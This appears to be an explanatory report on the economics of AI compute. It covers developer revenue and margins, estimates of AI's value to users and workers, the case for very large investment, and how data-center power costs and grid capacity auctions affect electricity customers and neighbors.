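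Serving customers is profitable for Anthropic. Tom's Hardware calculates that in the first half of 2026, the company kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving, up from 12 cents a year earlier, and 66 cents after also subtracting marketing and the fees of cloud companies that resell Claude. That margin has to cover training and research, which use most of the compute. Spending on inference has therefore already paid off, but the return on the latest research spending depends on future sales.

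OpenAI's record is weaker. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, gives its 2025 revenue and loss from leaked accounts. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts its compute spending at $16 billion in 2025 and a planned $50 billion in 2026. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI had $10 billion in revenue and an operating loss of $10.9 billion (Jin, *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*).

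The latest run rates, which project recent sales over a full year, have diverged further. Anthropic's run rate reached $81 billion at the end of October, up $10 billion in a month, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged since September and nearly 20% below its internal plan, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026), a commentary hostile to the company. The two companies calculate run rates differently, and in October investors who had applied Anthropic's method to OpenAI learned they had overestimated its revenue by $20 billion, according to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap*.

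Shulman predicted that revenue, which had historically grown as the 0.2 power of compute, would come to grow at least in proportion to compute, meaning an exponent of 1 or more. These accounts allow a first check of that prediction. The exponent is the logarithm of the factor by which revenue grew, divided by the logarithm of the factor by which compute grew.

- OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $6 billion to over $20 billion during 2025 while its data center capacity rose from 0.6 to 1.9 GW, figures its finance chief published and Storyboard18's *OpenAI revenue tops $20 billion as computing capacity triples* reports. That gives an exponent of about 1, or 0.8 if one counts the computing speed of the chips instead of their power.
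- OpenAI's expected figures for 2026 against 2025, measured by spending, give about 0.9.
- Anthropic's revenue rose 14-fold between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, and its compute spending 3.8-fold, for an exponent of about 2. From the second quarter of 2026 to the third, the exponent was only 0.7.

All of these are far above 0.2, which somewhat supports Shulman. But his figure was for a whole industry, and two fast-growing companies may be taking customers from others. Causation also runs in both directions, since a company with more revenue can rent more compute.

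### Value to users beyond what they pay

Revenue doesn't measure most of the benefit people get from using a free chatbot. Economists use the term "consumer surplus" for the value users get beyond the price they pay. OpenAI has about 100 million paying ChatGPT customers, 8.5% of its weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026).

To estimate it, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, surveyed about 1,500 American users in July 2025 and 2,000 in March 2026. They asked each person whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month in exchange for one randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500. From the answers they fitted a curve of how many people would refuse at each price, and the area under the curve gave the average value per user. Multiplying by the number of users and by 12 months gave the annual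 total:

- July 2025: $98 × 98.8 million users × 12 = $116 billion
- March 2026: $124.50 × 115.3 million users × 12 = $172 billion

Users differ widely in how much they value chatbots. In 2026, half would have given them up for about $11 a month, while 12% refused even $500. Counted at $500 each, that 12% contributes $60 of the $124.50 average, or almost half. Some of them may value the tools at more than $500, in which case the total is too low. Others may have refused because they didn't take the offer seriously. The median was lower in earlier surveys, at $2 or $3 in 2025 (the paper gives both figures) and 52 cents in a small survey in December 2024. No one in these surveys had to give anything up, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that hypothetical answers can be biased.

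Even so, the surplus is probably several times what consumers pay. The paper compares it with worldwide consumer revenue of $14.2 billion in 2025, a figure from a Gartner forecast made halfway through that year. The surplus would still exceed that revenue if the survey had a large error.

A more serious limitation for decisions about compute is that the survey asked about losing every AI tool at once. The answers therefore measure the total value of chatbots, including whatever people would get from a two-year-old model. The rise between surveys is a better guide to what recent improvements added, though it also reflects habit and familiarity. Of the $56 billion increase, about $31 billion came from higher value per user, $20 billion from new users, and the rest from the interaction between the two. A third survey, reported by Nguyen in *What is generative AI worth?*, put the total at $183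 billion in July 2026, but value per user had fallen slightly since March, and new users accounted for the growth.

### Effects on productivity

Studies of workers can measure AI's effect on output without relying on hypothetical questions. Noy and Zhang (2023) gave 453 professionals short writing tasks and let a randomly chosen half use ChatGPT. Those with access took 40% less time, and graders rated their work 18% higher. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 customer-support agents as their employer introduced an AI assistant to different teams at different times. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues an hour, and the least experienced gained most.

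In an experiment with 758 management consultants, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) found that those who used GPT-4 worked 25% faster and did better work on tasks within its ability. On a task chosen to be beyond its ability, they were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those who didn't use it. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) found that 16 experienced programmers, working on software they knew well, took 19% longer on tasks where they could use the AI tools of early 2025, though they believed they had been faster. Coding tools have improved greatly since then, so that result is weak evidence about current ones.

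All four studies compare having AI with not having it. Merali (2024) came closer to measuring the return on extra compute. He gave 300 professional translators access to one of 13 language models that differed in training compute. For each tenfold increase in compute, the translators finished 12.3% faster. At $50 an hour, that saves about $6.15 on a job that used to take an hour. If the larger run costs an extra $4.5 billion, it pays for itself after about 730 million such hours, a year's work for about 370,000 people. Far more people than that use ChatGPT each week, so a modest improvement can justify a very large fixed cost. But the saving has to hold for many kinds of work, and for models much larger than those in the experiment.

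A follow-up by Merali (2025) with more than 500 consultants, analysts and managers separated the effects of compute and algorithms. Each year of model progress cut task time by 8%. Merali attributed 56% of the gain to compute and 44% to better algorithms, close to the split that the halving times imply. The gains were smaller on tasks that required the model to use software tools.

Results like these do not translate directly into national productivity, because AI affects only some tasks and firms take time to reorganize. Forecasts therefore vary widely. Slides by Collis list three estimates of AI's effect on annual productivity growth: at most 0.07 percentage points from Daron Acemoglu, 0.5 from Tyler Cowen and 1.5 from Goldman Sachs.

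### The case for spending trillions

If AI could eventually do most human work, current revenue would be a poor guide to what compute is worth. Epoch AI built the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, or GATE, to estimate how much a rational world would then invest. In the model, investment goes to chips and research. At the starting price of an H100, a dollar buys about 10¹⁸ operations a year. Hardware research makes new chips cheaper per operation, while software research makes every operation more useful, including on old chips. The economist Ben Golub praised this distinction in an outside review. Both kinds of research have diminishing returns. Epoch AI also included a steep penalty for expanding chip production quickly.

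Training compute determines which tasks AI can do, and inference compute determines how many "digital workers" do them. These workers combine with people, machines and natural resources to produce the world's output, part of which is reinvested in AI.

An imaginary planner who controls the whole economy chooses how much to invest each year to maximize the value of all present and future consumption, discounted for time. In effect, this applies the marginal rule to every year at once.

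*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that the best level of AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, or about 24% of world output, under the GATE model's default settings. Epoch AI's announcement of the model, *GATE* (2025), gives a similar figure of 20%. Actual capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, or almost 1% of world output.

The enormous sum is explained by the potential payoff. People worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year from work. Suppose automating all of that work would be worth the same amount each year, and spending $1 trillion now might bring full automation forward from eleven years away to ten. At a discount rate of 10%, the extra year of automation is worth about $19 trillion today, so a 6% chance of gaining it would justify the spending.

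This simple version has two weak points. First, the wages paid for a job don't measure the gain from automating it if the worker then stays idle, because the world gains leisure but no output. The full benefit comes only if people do something else of value or the machines produce much more than people did. Second, innovators may keep little of the gain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators kept about 3% of the social return on major advances in the late twentieth century. That share of $19 trillion is less than $600 billion, so a company that expected it would not spend $1 trillion even if success were certain, though society might still want it to.

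Potlogea and Ho tested several reasons why real investment is so much lower than the model's. Letting developers capture only part of the benefit of their research barely changed the model's initial investment. Adding a 50% chance that AI can never automate more than 30% of tasks cut initial investment from 24% of world output to 15%. That reduction is surprisingly small, but even the pessimistic case allows rapid growth, because automating 30% of tasks in the default simulation is enough for the world economy to grow by more than 20% a year.

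The result therefore depends mainly on the link between compute and automation. In GATE, enough compute and innovation can automate every task, and software can replace a person without a robot. Epoch AI warns against treating the outputs as precise predictions, and Potlogea and Ho consider the model's forecast of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. They still take the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, to be weighed against the harm AI may do. That seems fair for someone who already thinks more compute is likely to lead to full automation, but the model assumes this link, so it isn't independent evidence for it.

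Continued growth at the recent pace would soon test the premise. The leading developers have increased their compute partly by taking a larger share of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI calculates that once they use most of those chips, quadrupling their compute each year would require the world's AI capital spending to more than double annually. From a base of $1 trillion, that is feasible only if AI has begun to speed up the whole economy.

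### Debt, aging chips and imitation

Anthropic raised $81 billion in its November stock market listing, but it has signed purchase commitments and leases worth $895 billion, nearly all for compute. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest deals alone will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the capacity arrives, more than the company's current run rate. Many of the payments are due whether or not it uses the chips. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that misjudging the growth of demand by one year could bankrupt the company.

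Much of the financing is borrowed, and some of it comes from companies that Anthropic then pays for computing. In one arrangement, a company created for the purpose borrows money, buys chips and rents them to Anthropic, while the chipmaker Broadcom guarantees the debt. The first such deal raised $35 billion. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic, which has promised to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's computing services. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also resell Claude, and sales through their marketplaces made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. When the same companies are investors, suppliers and distributors, their willingness to pay is weaker evidence of value than an outside customer's.

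The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, called this financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that trouble in one part of the financial system was becoming more likely to spread to others. The Bank expects the largest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice the 2025 total and about 8% of all borrowing by highly rated companies, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). It thinks the boom may also be raising interest rates for everyone else, which would be a cost to people who never chose to invest in AI. The damage so far has been small. Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* reports that major share indices had fallen 4–6% in three months, with limited effects on other markets.

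Heavy borrowing sets a deadline for the compute to produce value, because lenders want repayment on schedule, while Altman's condition was only that the value arrive eventually. The borrowing doesn't show that the compute is worth less than it costs, since railways and electric grids also needed debt.

The deadline matters more for chips than for railways because chips lose value quickly. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year. If so, new hardware will do the work of a chip bought today for 23% less after one year and 54% less after three. Each $100 billion of chips then has to earn about $23 billion in its first year to make up for the lost value. A shortage can offset this loss for a while. Hourly chip rental prices rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, so owners of older chips did well. Their chips would lose value once supply caught up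 with demand.

A lead in capability can disappear even faster. OpenAI's share of combined business spending on OpenAI and Anthropic rose from about 20% in January 2026 to nearly 60% in the weeks after it released GPT-6 in September. It then fell back to the mid-30s, according to Journal data reported by Freedom Bunker. Leading developers also face cheaper competitors. In a Capgemini survey cited by Khaleej Times, 59% of executives at large companies planned to use more open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because AI costs had exceeded their budgets. Peter Singlehurst of Baillie Gifford, an investor in Anthropic, is betting instead that most of the value will go to whoever is at the frontier.

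A training run can lose money for investors and still benefit society, unless it merely duplicated a rival's. If rivals match a developer's new model within months, the developer can charge a premium only for those months and may never recover the cost of the research, but its customers then get similar capability at a lower price.

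## Electricity's share of the cost and what AI companies can pay for it

A developer with only a few years to earn back the price of its chips cares more about how soon they start running than about the price of electricity. Power makes up about 6% of the yearly cost of a large AI data center, so tripling the price of electricity would raise the total by about an eighth. AI companies can therefore pay more for power than most other industries, though some delays are hard to avoid even by paying more.

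### The yearly cost of a 1 GW site

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts the typical cost of an AI data center at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. Computing hardware accounts for $30 billion of that, and the building, cooling, electrical equipment and land make up the other $14 billion. The cost is closer to $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power, because cooling and losses take up part of each gigawatt.

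A capital recovery factor converts these purchase prices into yearly costs. It is the annual payment, per dollar spent, that recovers the money with interest over the equipment's working life. Epoch AI's cost model uses 0.24 for hardware and 0.13 for the facility. If capital costs 8–9% a year, those factors imply working lives of a little over five years for the hardware and about 13 years for the facility.

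For electricity, the model assumes that the equipment runs at 71% of its capacity on average, that the facility adds 14% for cooling and losses, and that power costs $83.40 per megawatt-hour (MWh), or 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour:

1,000 MW × 0.71 × 1.14 × 8,760 hours = 7.1 million MWh a year

7.1 million MWh × $83.40 = $0.59 billion a year

The table separates networking from the rest of the hardware using an estimate by the research firm Bernstein, reported in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). The estimate implies that networking makes up a little under a quarter of hardware spending.

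| Item | Purchase cost ($ billion) | Yearly cost ($ billion) | Share of yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | 23.2 | 5.6 | 58% |
| Networking | 6.8 | 1.6 | 17% |
| Building, cooling, electrical equipment, land | 14.0 | 1.8 | 19% |
| Electricity | – | 0.6 | 6% |
| Total | 44.0 | 9.6 | 100% |

The total leaves out staff, maintenance and taxes. Epoch AI's full model includes them but assumes cheaper servers, and arrives at $8.5 billion a year, of which electricity is 7%. Raising the price of power changes the breakdown as follows:

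| Price of power | Electricity ($ billion a year) | Total ($ billion a year) | Electricity's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $83 per MWh | 0.6 | 9.6 | 6% |
| Doubled, $167 | 1.2 | 10.2 | 12% |
| Tripled, $250 | 1.8 | 10.8 | 16% |

Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, gives a similar figure for a single chip. He says in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* that doubling the price of power would raise the cost of running an H100 from $1.40 to $1.50 an hour.

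Electricity's share of the cost depends on the assumptions about hardware. In Epoch AI's model, the share is 5% if the hardware lasts three years, which makes the yearly cost about $13 billion, and 8% if it lasts seven, which makes it $7 billion. Bernstein assumes a cheaper $35 billion site and more expensive power at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. With those figures and the same recovery factors, the share is about 16% if the site runs at full load all year. Patel's own range is 10–15%. Newer sites probably fall at the low end, since *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* (Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos, 2026) puts the building cost at $50 billion per gigawatt.

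Cheap electricity is therefore a weak substitute for good chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* found American data centers much more cost-efficient than Chinese ones, even though power is cheaper in China.

### Revenue per megawatt-hour

At the end of 2025, OpenAI had annualized revenue of just over $20 billion and about 1.9 GW of capacity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) concludes that the 1.9 GW most likely refers to the computing equipment alone. At the cost model's utilization and overhead, that capacity uses 13.5 million MWh a year, so OpenAI earns about $1,500 in revenue per megawatt-hour.

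Anthropic's revenue per MWh started lower than OpenAI's and has overtaken it. At the end of 2025, Anthropic's revenue run rate was $9 billion on roughly 1.4 GW, or about $900 per MWh. The capacity figure comes from an OpenAI memo to investors, so it may be biased. Outside forecasts cited by Epoch AI put each company at 5–6 GW by the end of 2026. At that capacity, Anthropic's latest run rate of $81 billion would come to $1,900–2,300 per MWh, and OpenAI's of about $50 billion to $1,200–1,400.

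These averages spread revenue over all of a company's compute, including research. Tom's Hardware calculates that serving customers takes at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending, so a megawatt-hour used to serve them brings in perhaps four times the average. Ontiveros and colleagues simulated a cluster used only to sell a frontier model's answers to software developers at list prices. It earned more than $100 billion per gigawatt a year, or $14,000 per MWh. No AI company earns that much across all its compute, because research and free users bring in no direct revenue.

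A company can't spend all of this revenue on power, because it also has to pay for the chips. In the cost breakdown, hardware and facility come to about $1,270 per MWh. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) estimates that a cloud company can rent out a gigawatt for $10–12 billion a year, or $1,400–1,700 per MWh. The company could then pay $140–420 per MWh for power and break even, not counting staff and maintenance. Once it owns the chips, it should keep running them even at far higher power prices, because switching them off would not recover what it paid for them.

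A fall in revenue would hurt a new project more than expensive power would. If revenue fell to $1,000 per MWh, the site in the example would lose money even with free electricity. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* raises the possibility that demand for Anthropic's products is nearing saturation, which cheap power could not make up for.

### What other users can pay

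Data centers can operate at much higher electricity prices than aluminum smelters. *Strategic Loads* (Seo, 2026) summarizes a study by SAFE, an American energy-security group, which found that smelting takes 13–16 MWh per metric ton and that electricity makes up about 40% of the cost. A new smelter needs power at around $40 per MWh for decades, while data centers have shown they can operate at about $115. Alcoa's finance chief gave similar figures of $30–40 for smelters and more than $100 for data centers, as quoted in S&P Global's *Data center-driven power prices pose major challenge for US primary aluminum sector* (2026).

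Bitcoin miners run specialized computers that earn newly issued coins and transaction fees. In *Bitcoin Miners Face Record Pressure With Hashprice Below $20*, Belov (2026) calculates that on 6 December a new machine earned enough to pay at most $59 per megawatt-hour (MWh), the amount of electricity an American household uses in about five weeks. An older machine could pay at most $35. According to Ostrovsky, average US electricity prices have stayed between $150 and $200 per MWh since 2000, adjusted for inflation.

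| User | Power price it pays or can afford ($ per MWh) | Revenue ($ per MWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Older bitcoin machine | up to 35 | 35 |
| New aluminum smelter | 30–40 | about 100 needed to break even |
| New bitcoin machine | up to 59 | 59 |
| Average US industrial customer | 81 (2024) | varies |
| US household | roughly 150–200 | none |
| AI cloud company | 115 shown; 140–420 at break-even | 1,400–1,700 |
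| OpenAI, end of 2025 | – | about 1,500 |
| Anthropic, late 2026 | – | 1,900–2,300 |

Doubling the price of power raises a smelter's costs by about 40% and a data center's by 6%, so the smelter closes first. Century Aluminum idled its smelter in Hawesville, Kentucky, in 2022 because of high energy prices. In early 2026 it sold the site for $200 million to TeraWulf, a bitcoin miner that also builds AI data centers. Anthropic has signed a 20-year lease there, according to 凤凰网's *美国制造业最大对手，出现了* (2026), a Chinese article drawing on Bloomberg's reporting. Home notes in *Power trumps tariffs as another US aluminium smelter shuts* that a 50% tariff on imported aluminum did not save the smelter.

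Alcoa closed another old smelter, Massena East in New York State, in 2014, when the plant could no longer compete with cheaper producers abroad. Bitcoin miners have used part of the building since 2018, and their parent company now wants to turn the site into a data center of up to 635 MW. AI makes a return to aluminum much less likely there, though it did not cause the smelter to close.

Many miners are making the same switch. *Mining Faces AI Competition*, by Frances, describes a CoinShares report which found that publicly listed miners could earn as much as 70% of their revenue from AI by the end of 2026, up from about 30%. The switch takes a lot of capital, because an AI site costs $8–15 million per megawatt to build, compared with $0.7–1 million for a mining site. Mining can tolerate interruptions, so it may move toward cheap power that is available only part of the time.

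Households pay more per megawatt-hour than data centers do, partly because delivering power to many small customers costs more. New demand from data centers can affect household bills, even though households don't bid directly against them for power.

### Why the highest bidder may not create the most value

A bid for power reflects what the bidder can earn from it, and those earnings can change even when the bidder's work is just as useful to society. Between 29 November and 6 December 2026, bitcoin mining revenue per unit of computing power fell by 27%. The most a miner could pay for electricity fell with it, although bitcoin was presumably about as useful to society as it had been a week earlier.

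Bids can also leave out benefits to others. Hawesville was the last US smelter able to make high-purity aluminum for defense, according to Seo. The military normally buys only about 5% of the primary aluminum used in the country, but participants in a 2025 war game were told to plan for a fivefold increase in defense demand. A commercial smelter earns nothing for being available in a war that may never happen, so its bid for power understates its value to the country, though it is hard to say by how much. SAFE campaigns for subsidies to smelters, and allies such as Canada can supply much of the metal.

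The AI revenue behind the bids includes sales to customers who break the seller's terms of service. Anthropic estimates that such customers provided 5–7% of its 2026 revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. They probably include rival developers training their own models on Claude's answers. Those rivals may offer the public cheaper models, so the revenue is a poor guide to social value, which could be higher or lower.

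### The cost of waiting six months

Suppose a company has finished a 1 GW site and installed the chips, but has to wait six months for power. At a rental price of $10–12 billion a year, it loses $5–6 billion in revenue and saves about $0.3 billion on electricity, for a net loss of $4.7–5.7 billion. The hardware and building cost $9.0 billion a year whether or not they run, or $4.5 billion over the six months, but this is not an additional loss because the missing revenue would have paid for them.

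The company can't fully make up the lost time by running the chips longer, because better chips will be on sale by then. Six months is a tenth of a chip's five-year life, and Patel argues that the first six months are the most valuable while computing is scarce. If the company learns of the delay early enough to postpone buying the hardware, it avoids $3.6 billion of the cost, and the loss shrinks to $1.1–2.1 billion.

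By comparison, tripling the price of power adds only $1.2 billion a year. A company that has already installed its chips would do better to pay triple the price for four years than to wait six months. A company that could postpone its hardware would also do better to pay than to wait if the higher price lasted less than a year.

This is why developers accept inefficient generators at their own sites. At one Texas campus described by Pandey and colleagues, 2.3 GW of gas engines will supply 1.4 GW of computing equipment, with the excess covering cooling and breakdowns. At that ratio, and at $1,700–2,000 per kilowatt, generators for a 1 GW site cost $2.8–3.3 billion, well below the revenue from six months of operation. Gas plants that use their waste heat to drive a second turbine get 50–80% more electricity from the same fuel than simple turbines do. If gas costs $4 per million British thermal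 units, the simple turbines' extra fuel would cost only $0.1–0.2 billion a year.

Companies that need computing power quickly pay even more. Ontiveros and colleagues report prices of up to $50 billion per gigawatt per year for large clusters available within months, about four times the ordinary rate. SemiAnalysis sells forecasts to the industry, and few of these contracts are public. But Anthropic has agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for xAI's original 300 MW data center in Memphis and part of a second one.

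### Where money stops helping

Regulators generally set retail electricity rates to cover a utility's costs, so utilities can't sell connections to the highest bidder, and applicants wait in a queue. A place in the queue costs little compared with what it may be worth, so developers file speculative requests with several utilities at once, which makes serious projects wait longer. In mid-2024 the utility AEP Ohio had 35 GW of requests, 68% of which came from developers that controlled no land for their projects.

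Developers can avoid the queue for a grid connection by buying a site that already has one. The Hawesville smelter could make 252,000 metric tons of aluminum a year, which implies a steady draw of 370–460 MW. If a data center can use the same supply, opening it six months sooner is worth $1.4–2.1 billion in revenue, at least seven times what TeraWulf paid for the site. But few such sites exist, and buying one only changes who uses the connection. Developers can't all get more power by bidding higher until someone builds more lines and power plants.

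Expensive power would affect some AI companies much more than others. Much of the compute outside the frontier companies goes to smaller developers, open-weight models and systems that recommend content. A cloud company that rents out its chips for $10 billion per gigawatt breaks even when power costs about $140 per MWh, so a doubling to $167 would make its next site unprofitable. Anthropic, which earns around $2,000 per MWh, could easily absorb the increase. The chip shortage already has a similar effect. Patel has seen AI labs agree to pay up to $2.40 an hour for H100s on two- to three-year contracts, which crowds out the chips' previous users.

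Electricity could eventually matter more to frontier developers as well. Bernstein estimates that Nvidia's gross profit accounts for about 29% of all spending on AI data centers. Patel thinks energy could reach 30% of a cluster's cost, not far below its share in aluminum smelting, if developers switched to cheaper chips or competition cut that profit.

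## Costs borne by electricity customers, neighbors and the climate

The $9.6 billion a year that a developer spends on a 1 GW site is only part of the site's full marginal cost, which also includes effects on other people. New data centers can raise household electricity bills, gas turbines pollute the air nearby, and carbon dioxide from power plants adds to climate damage worldwide. By a standard estimate, the climate damage from a gas-powered site equals roughly 5–7% of the site's yearly cost. The effect on bills varies much more, and in some places a data center lowers them.

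### How a large customer can lower or raise rates

Much of a utility's spending, such as on lines, substations and power plants, stays the same however much electricity it sells. Suppose a utility has $2 billion a year in fixed costs and sells 20 million MWh a year, so customers pay $100 per MWh toward those costs. A new 1 GW AI site would then need the 7.1 million MWh a year calculated earlier.

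| Case | Fixed costs ($ billion a year) | Sales (million MWh) | Fixed cost per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the site | 2.0 | 20.0 | $100 |
| Site opens, existing equipment is enough | 2.0 | 27.1 | $74 |
| Site opens, utility adds plants and lines | 3.0 | 27.1 | $111 |
| Utility adds plants and lines, site never opens | 3.0 | 20.0 | $150 |

Other customers gain as long as the new equipment costs less than the $710 million a year the site contributes at the old rate. Large users usually pay a lower rate than households, which lowers that threshold. Other customers fare worst when the utility builds equipment for a data center that never opens.

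Studies of past prices mostly support the optimistic case. *Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States*, a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study by Wiser, O’Shaughnessy and colleagues, examines how state-level prices relate to demand and other influences such as gas prices, storms and wildfires. States where demand grew tended to have lower average prices. Ostrovsky adds that Virginia, Oregon and Iowa, which have some of the highest concentrations of data centers, often had smaller price increases than the national average between 2020 and 2025.

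*Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), a review by the consultancy E3, notes that the Berkeley pattern does not hold in the region run by the grid operator PJM. It also cites a Georgia Tech working paper that found a small average rise in rates in some US counties after their first data center arrived. Reason's *The Best Way To Keep Data Centers From Driving Up Electricity Costs* quotes an Institute for Energy Research review that found a slight but not statistically significant link between data centers and fast price increases.

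These studies report correlations. Developers look for places with cheap power and spare capacity, which would make data centers appear harmless even if they raised prices somewhat. Most of the data also comes from years when the grid had more spare capacity. The studies are good evidence that growing demand doesn't always raise bills, but they don't reliably predict what will happen in a region that is running short of power plants.

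### The PJM capacity auctions

PJM Interconnection, one such region, runs the grid for 67 million people in the District of Columbia and 13 states from the mid-Atlantic coast to Illinois. It has a market for electricity and a capacity market, which pays power plants to be available in a future year. PJM forecasts peak demand, adds a reserve, and accepts the cheapest offers until it has enough capacity. Every plant it accepts, old or new, receives the price of the highest accepted offer.

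A little extra demand can therefore raise the payment to the entire fleet. The price rose from $28.92 per megawatt per day for the year starting in June 2024 to $269.92 for the following year, according to Phillips, in *Maryland Wants PJM's December Auction Delayed Over Data Center Costs*. Regulators and state governors then agreed on a cap. The July 2026 auction, for the year starting in June 2028, reached that cap of $325:

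138,318 MW × $325 × 365 days = $16.4 billion

Customers will pay somewhat less than this in total, since some suppliers own plants or have long contracts at other prices (PJM, 2026). Even at the maximum price, PJM fell 6,831 MW short of its reliability standard. *Maryland Ratepayers Are Paying for Data Centers Built Elsewhere* (Phillips) reports that PJM's simulation of the same auction without a cap gave a price of $555 and a total of $29.7 billion.

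Monitoring Analytics, the independent monitor of PJM's markets, estimated how much lower the charges would have been without data centers. Its *Market Monitor Report* (2026) attributes $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion, or 38%, to data centers. It attributes $29.4 billion, or 46%, to them over the last four auctions.

Data centers will pay part of that increase. The latest forecast includes 21,470 MW of data center demand. If all of that demand appeared and paid the auction price, it would cover about $2.5 billion of the $6.3 billion. Other customers would pay the remaining $3.8 billion or so, about $57 a year for each person in the region. If many of the data centers are never built, other customers will pay a larger share.

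Capacity is only one part of the rise in PJM's wholesale prices, which the monitor breaks down as follows, in dollars per megawatt-hour:

| Component | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 49.2 | 72.7 | +23.5 |
| Capacity | 6.4 | 19.6 | +13.2 |
| Transmission | 18.8 | 19.9 | +1.1 |
| Other | 1.7 | 2.3 | +0.6 |
| Total | 76.2 | 114.5 | +38.3 |

The monitor calculates that data centers added $11.11 per megawatt-hour through the capacity market in 2026, at most 29% of the total rise. If suppliers passed that $11.11 on evenly, an average household would pay about $10 more a month.

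Winter weather contributed much of the larger increase, which was in the price of energy. January, when Winter Storm Fern struck, accounted for 42% of the half-year's energy costs. Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Finds PJM Wholesale Electricity Markets Competitive* (2026) attributes most of the increase in real-time energy prices to fuel and congested transmission lines. Data centers may have added to the congestion and to the demand for gas, but the monitor's $11.11 excludes any such effect, so the true figure could be higher.

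### Data centers, forecasts or market design

Much of the demand behind the auction prices does not exist yet. PJM's forecast of data center demand grew from 7.9 GW to 21.5 GW over the four auctions. In January 2026 the monitor found that forecasts of future data centers had raised capacity prices by 61%, and existing and committed ones by 4%, according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Watchdog* (2026).

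Utilities have already lowered some of those forecasts for large users. As a result, PJM may need as little as 630 MW of the about 6,800 MW it had planned to buy in a special "backstop" purchase to fill its shortfall, according to analysts at the investment bank Jefferies cited by Howland (2026) in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*. The price set in the July auction, which used the older, higher forecast, still stands.

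SemiAnalysis puts more of the blame on PJM. In *Full of Cold Air*, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) rebuilt the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity it needs and concluded that PJM undercounts the capacity of its existing plants by about 4 GW, because it ignores how much better gas turbines run in cold air and how much owners have done to protect plants from winter storms. They estimate that this cost customers $12 billion over two auctions. With a better model, PJM would have bought just 14 MW less in the first auction, but customers would have saved $6.7 billion because prices rise steeply when supply is tight.

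They also object that PJM pays old plants the high price needed to attract new ones, and that it offers one-year contracts that begin too soon for anyone to build a plant. The July auction attracted only 525 MW of new generation, according to an analysis cited by Fortune (2026). Texas has no capacity market and has also added many data centers, but Ostrovsky notes that its prices rose only about as much as the national average.

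SemiAnalysis sells energy data to the AI industry, so it has a reason to blame the grid operator rather than its own customers. But its account is compatible with the monitor's. If an auction is expensive only when demand is high and PJM also undercounts supply, correcting either problem would remove most of the cost. Each side can then attribute the same billions to a different cause, so adding the monitor's $29.4 billion to SemiAnalysis's $12 billion would count some of them twice. Data center growth, much of it speculative, seems to have set off the increase, and PJM's rules seem to have made it much larger.

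The next auction is due to run from 9 to 15 December 2026, and the monitor warns that data center forecasts could add another $5–10 billion in costs. Consumer advocates from five states have asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity markets, to postpone the auction until PJM takes data centers out of the forecast. PJM's board agrees that data centers are a root cause of the shortage but refuses to delay. It argues that buying less capacity would make blackouts more likely, and that the cap already keeps prices from rising above current levels.

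New transmission lines have caused a similar dispute. Maryland's consumer advocate says PJM's rules assign the state $2 billion in capital costs for lines that data centers made necessary, though hardly any of those data centers are in Maryland. The advocate expects this to add about $1.6 billion to bills over ten years.

### Gas turbines in Memphis

A developer that generates its own power avoids most of these effects on other customers' bills, but it may pollute the air. The best-known case is Colossus 1, the xAI data center in Memphis that trained Grok 4.

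In 2024 xAI took over an empty appliance factory in southwest Memphis, near the mostly Black neighborhood of Boxtown. The factory's grid connection could supply only about 8 MW at first, and the Tennessee Valley Authority, the region's federal power supplier, did not approve 150 MW until November. xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers and had a 140 MW data center running in 122 days. The turbines reportedly lacked pollution controls. In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, counted 35 of them in aerial photographs, with a combined capacity of about 420 MW.

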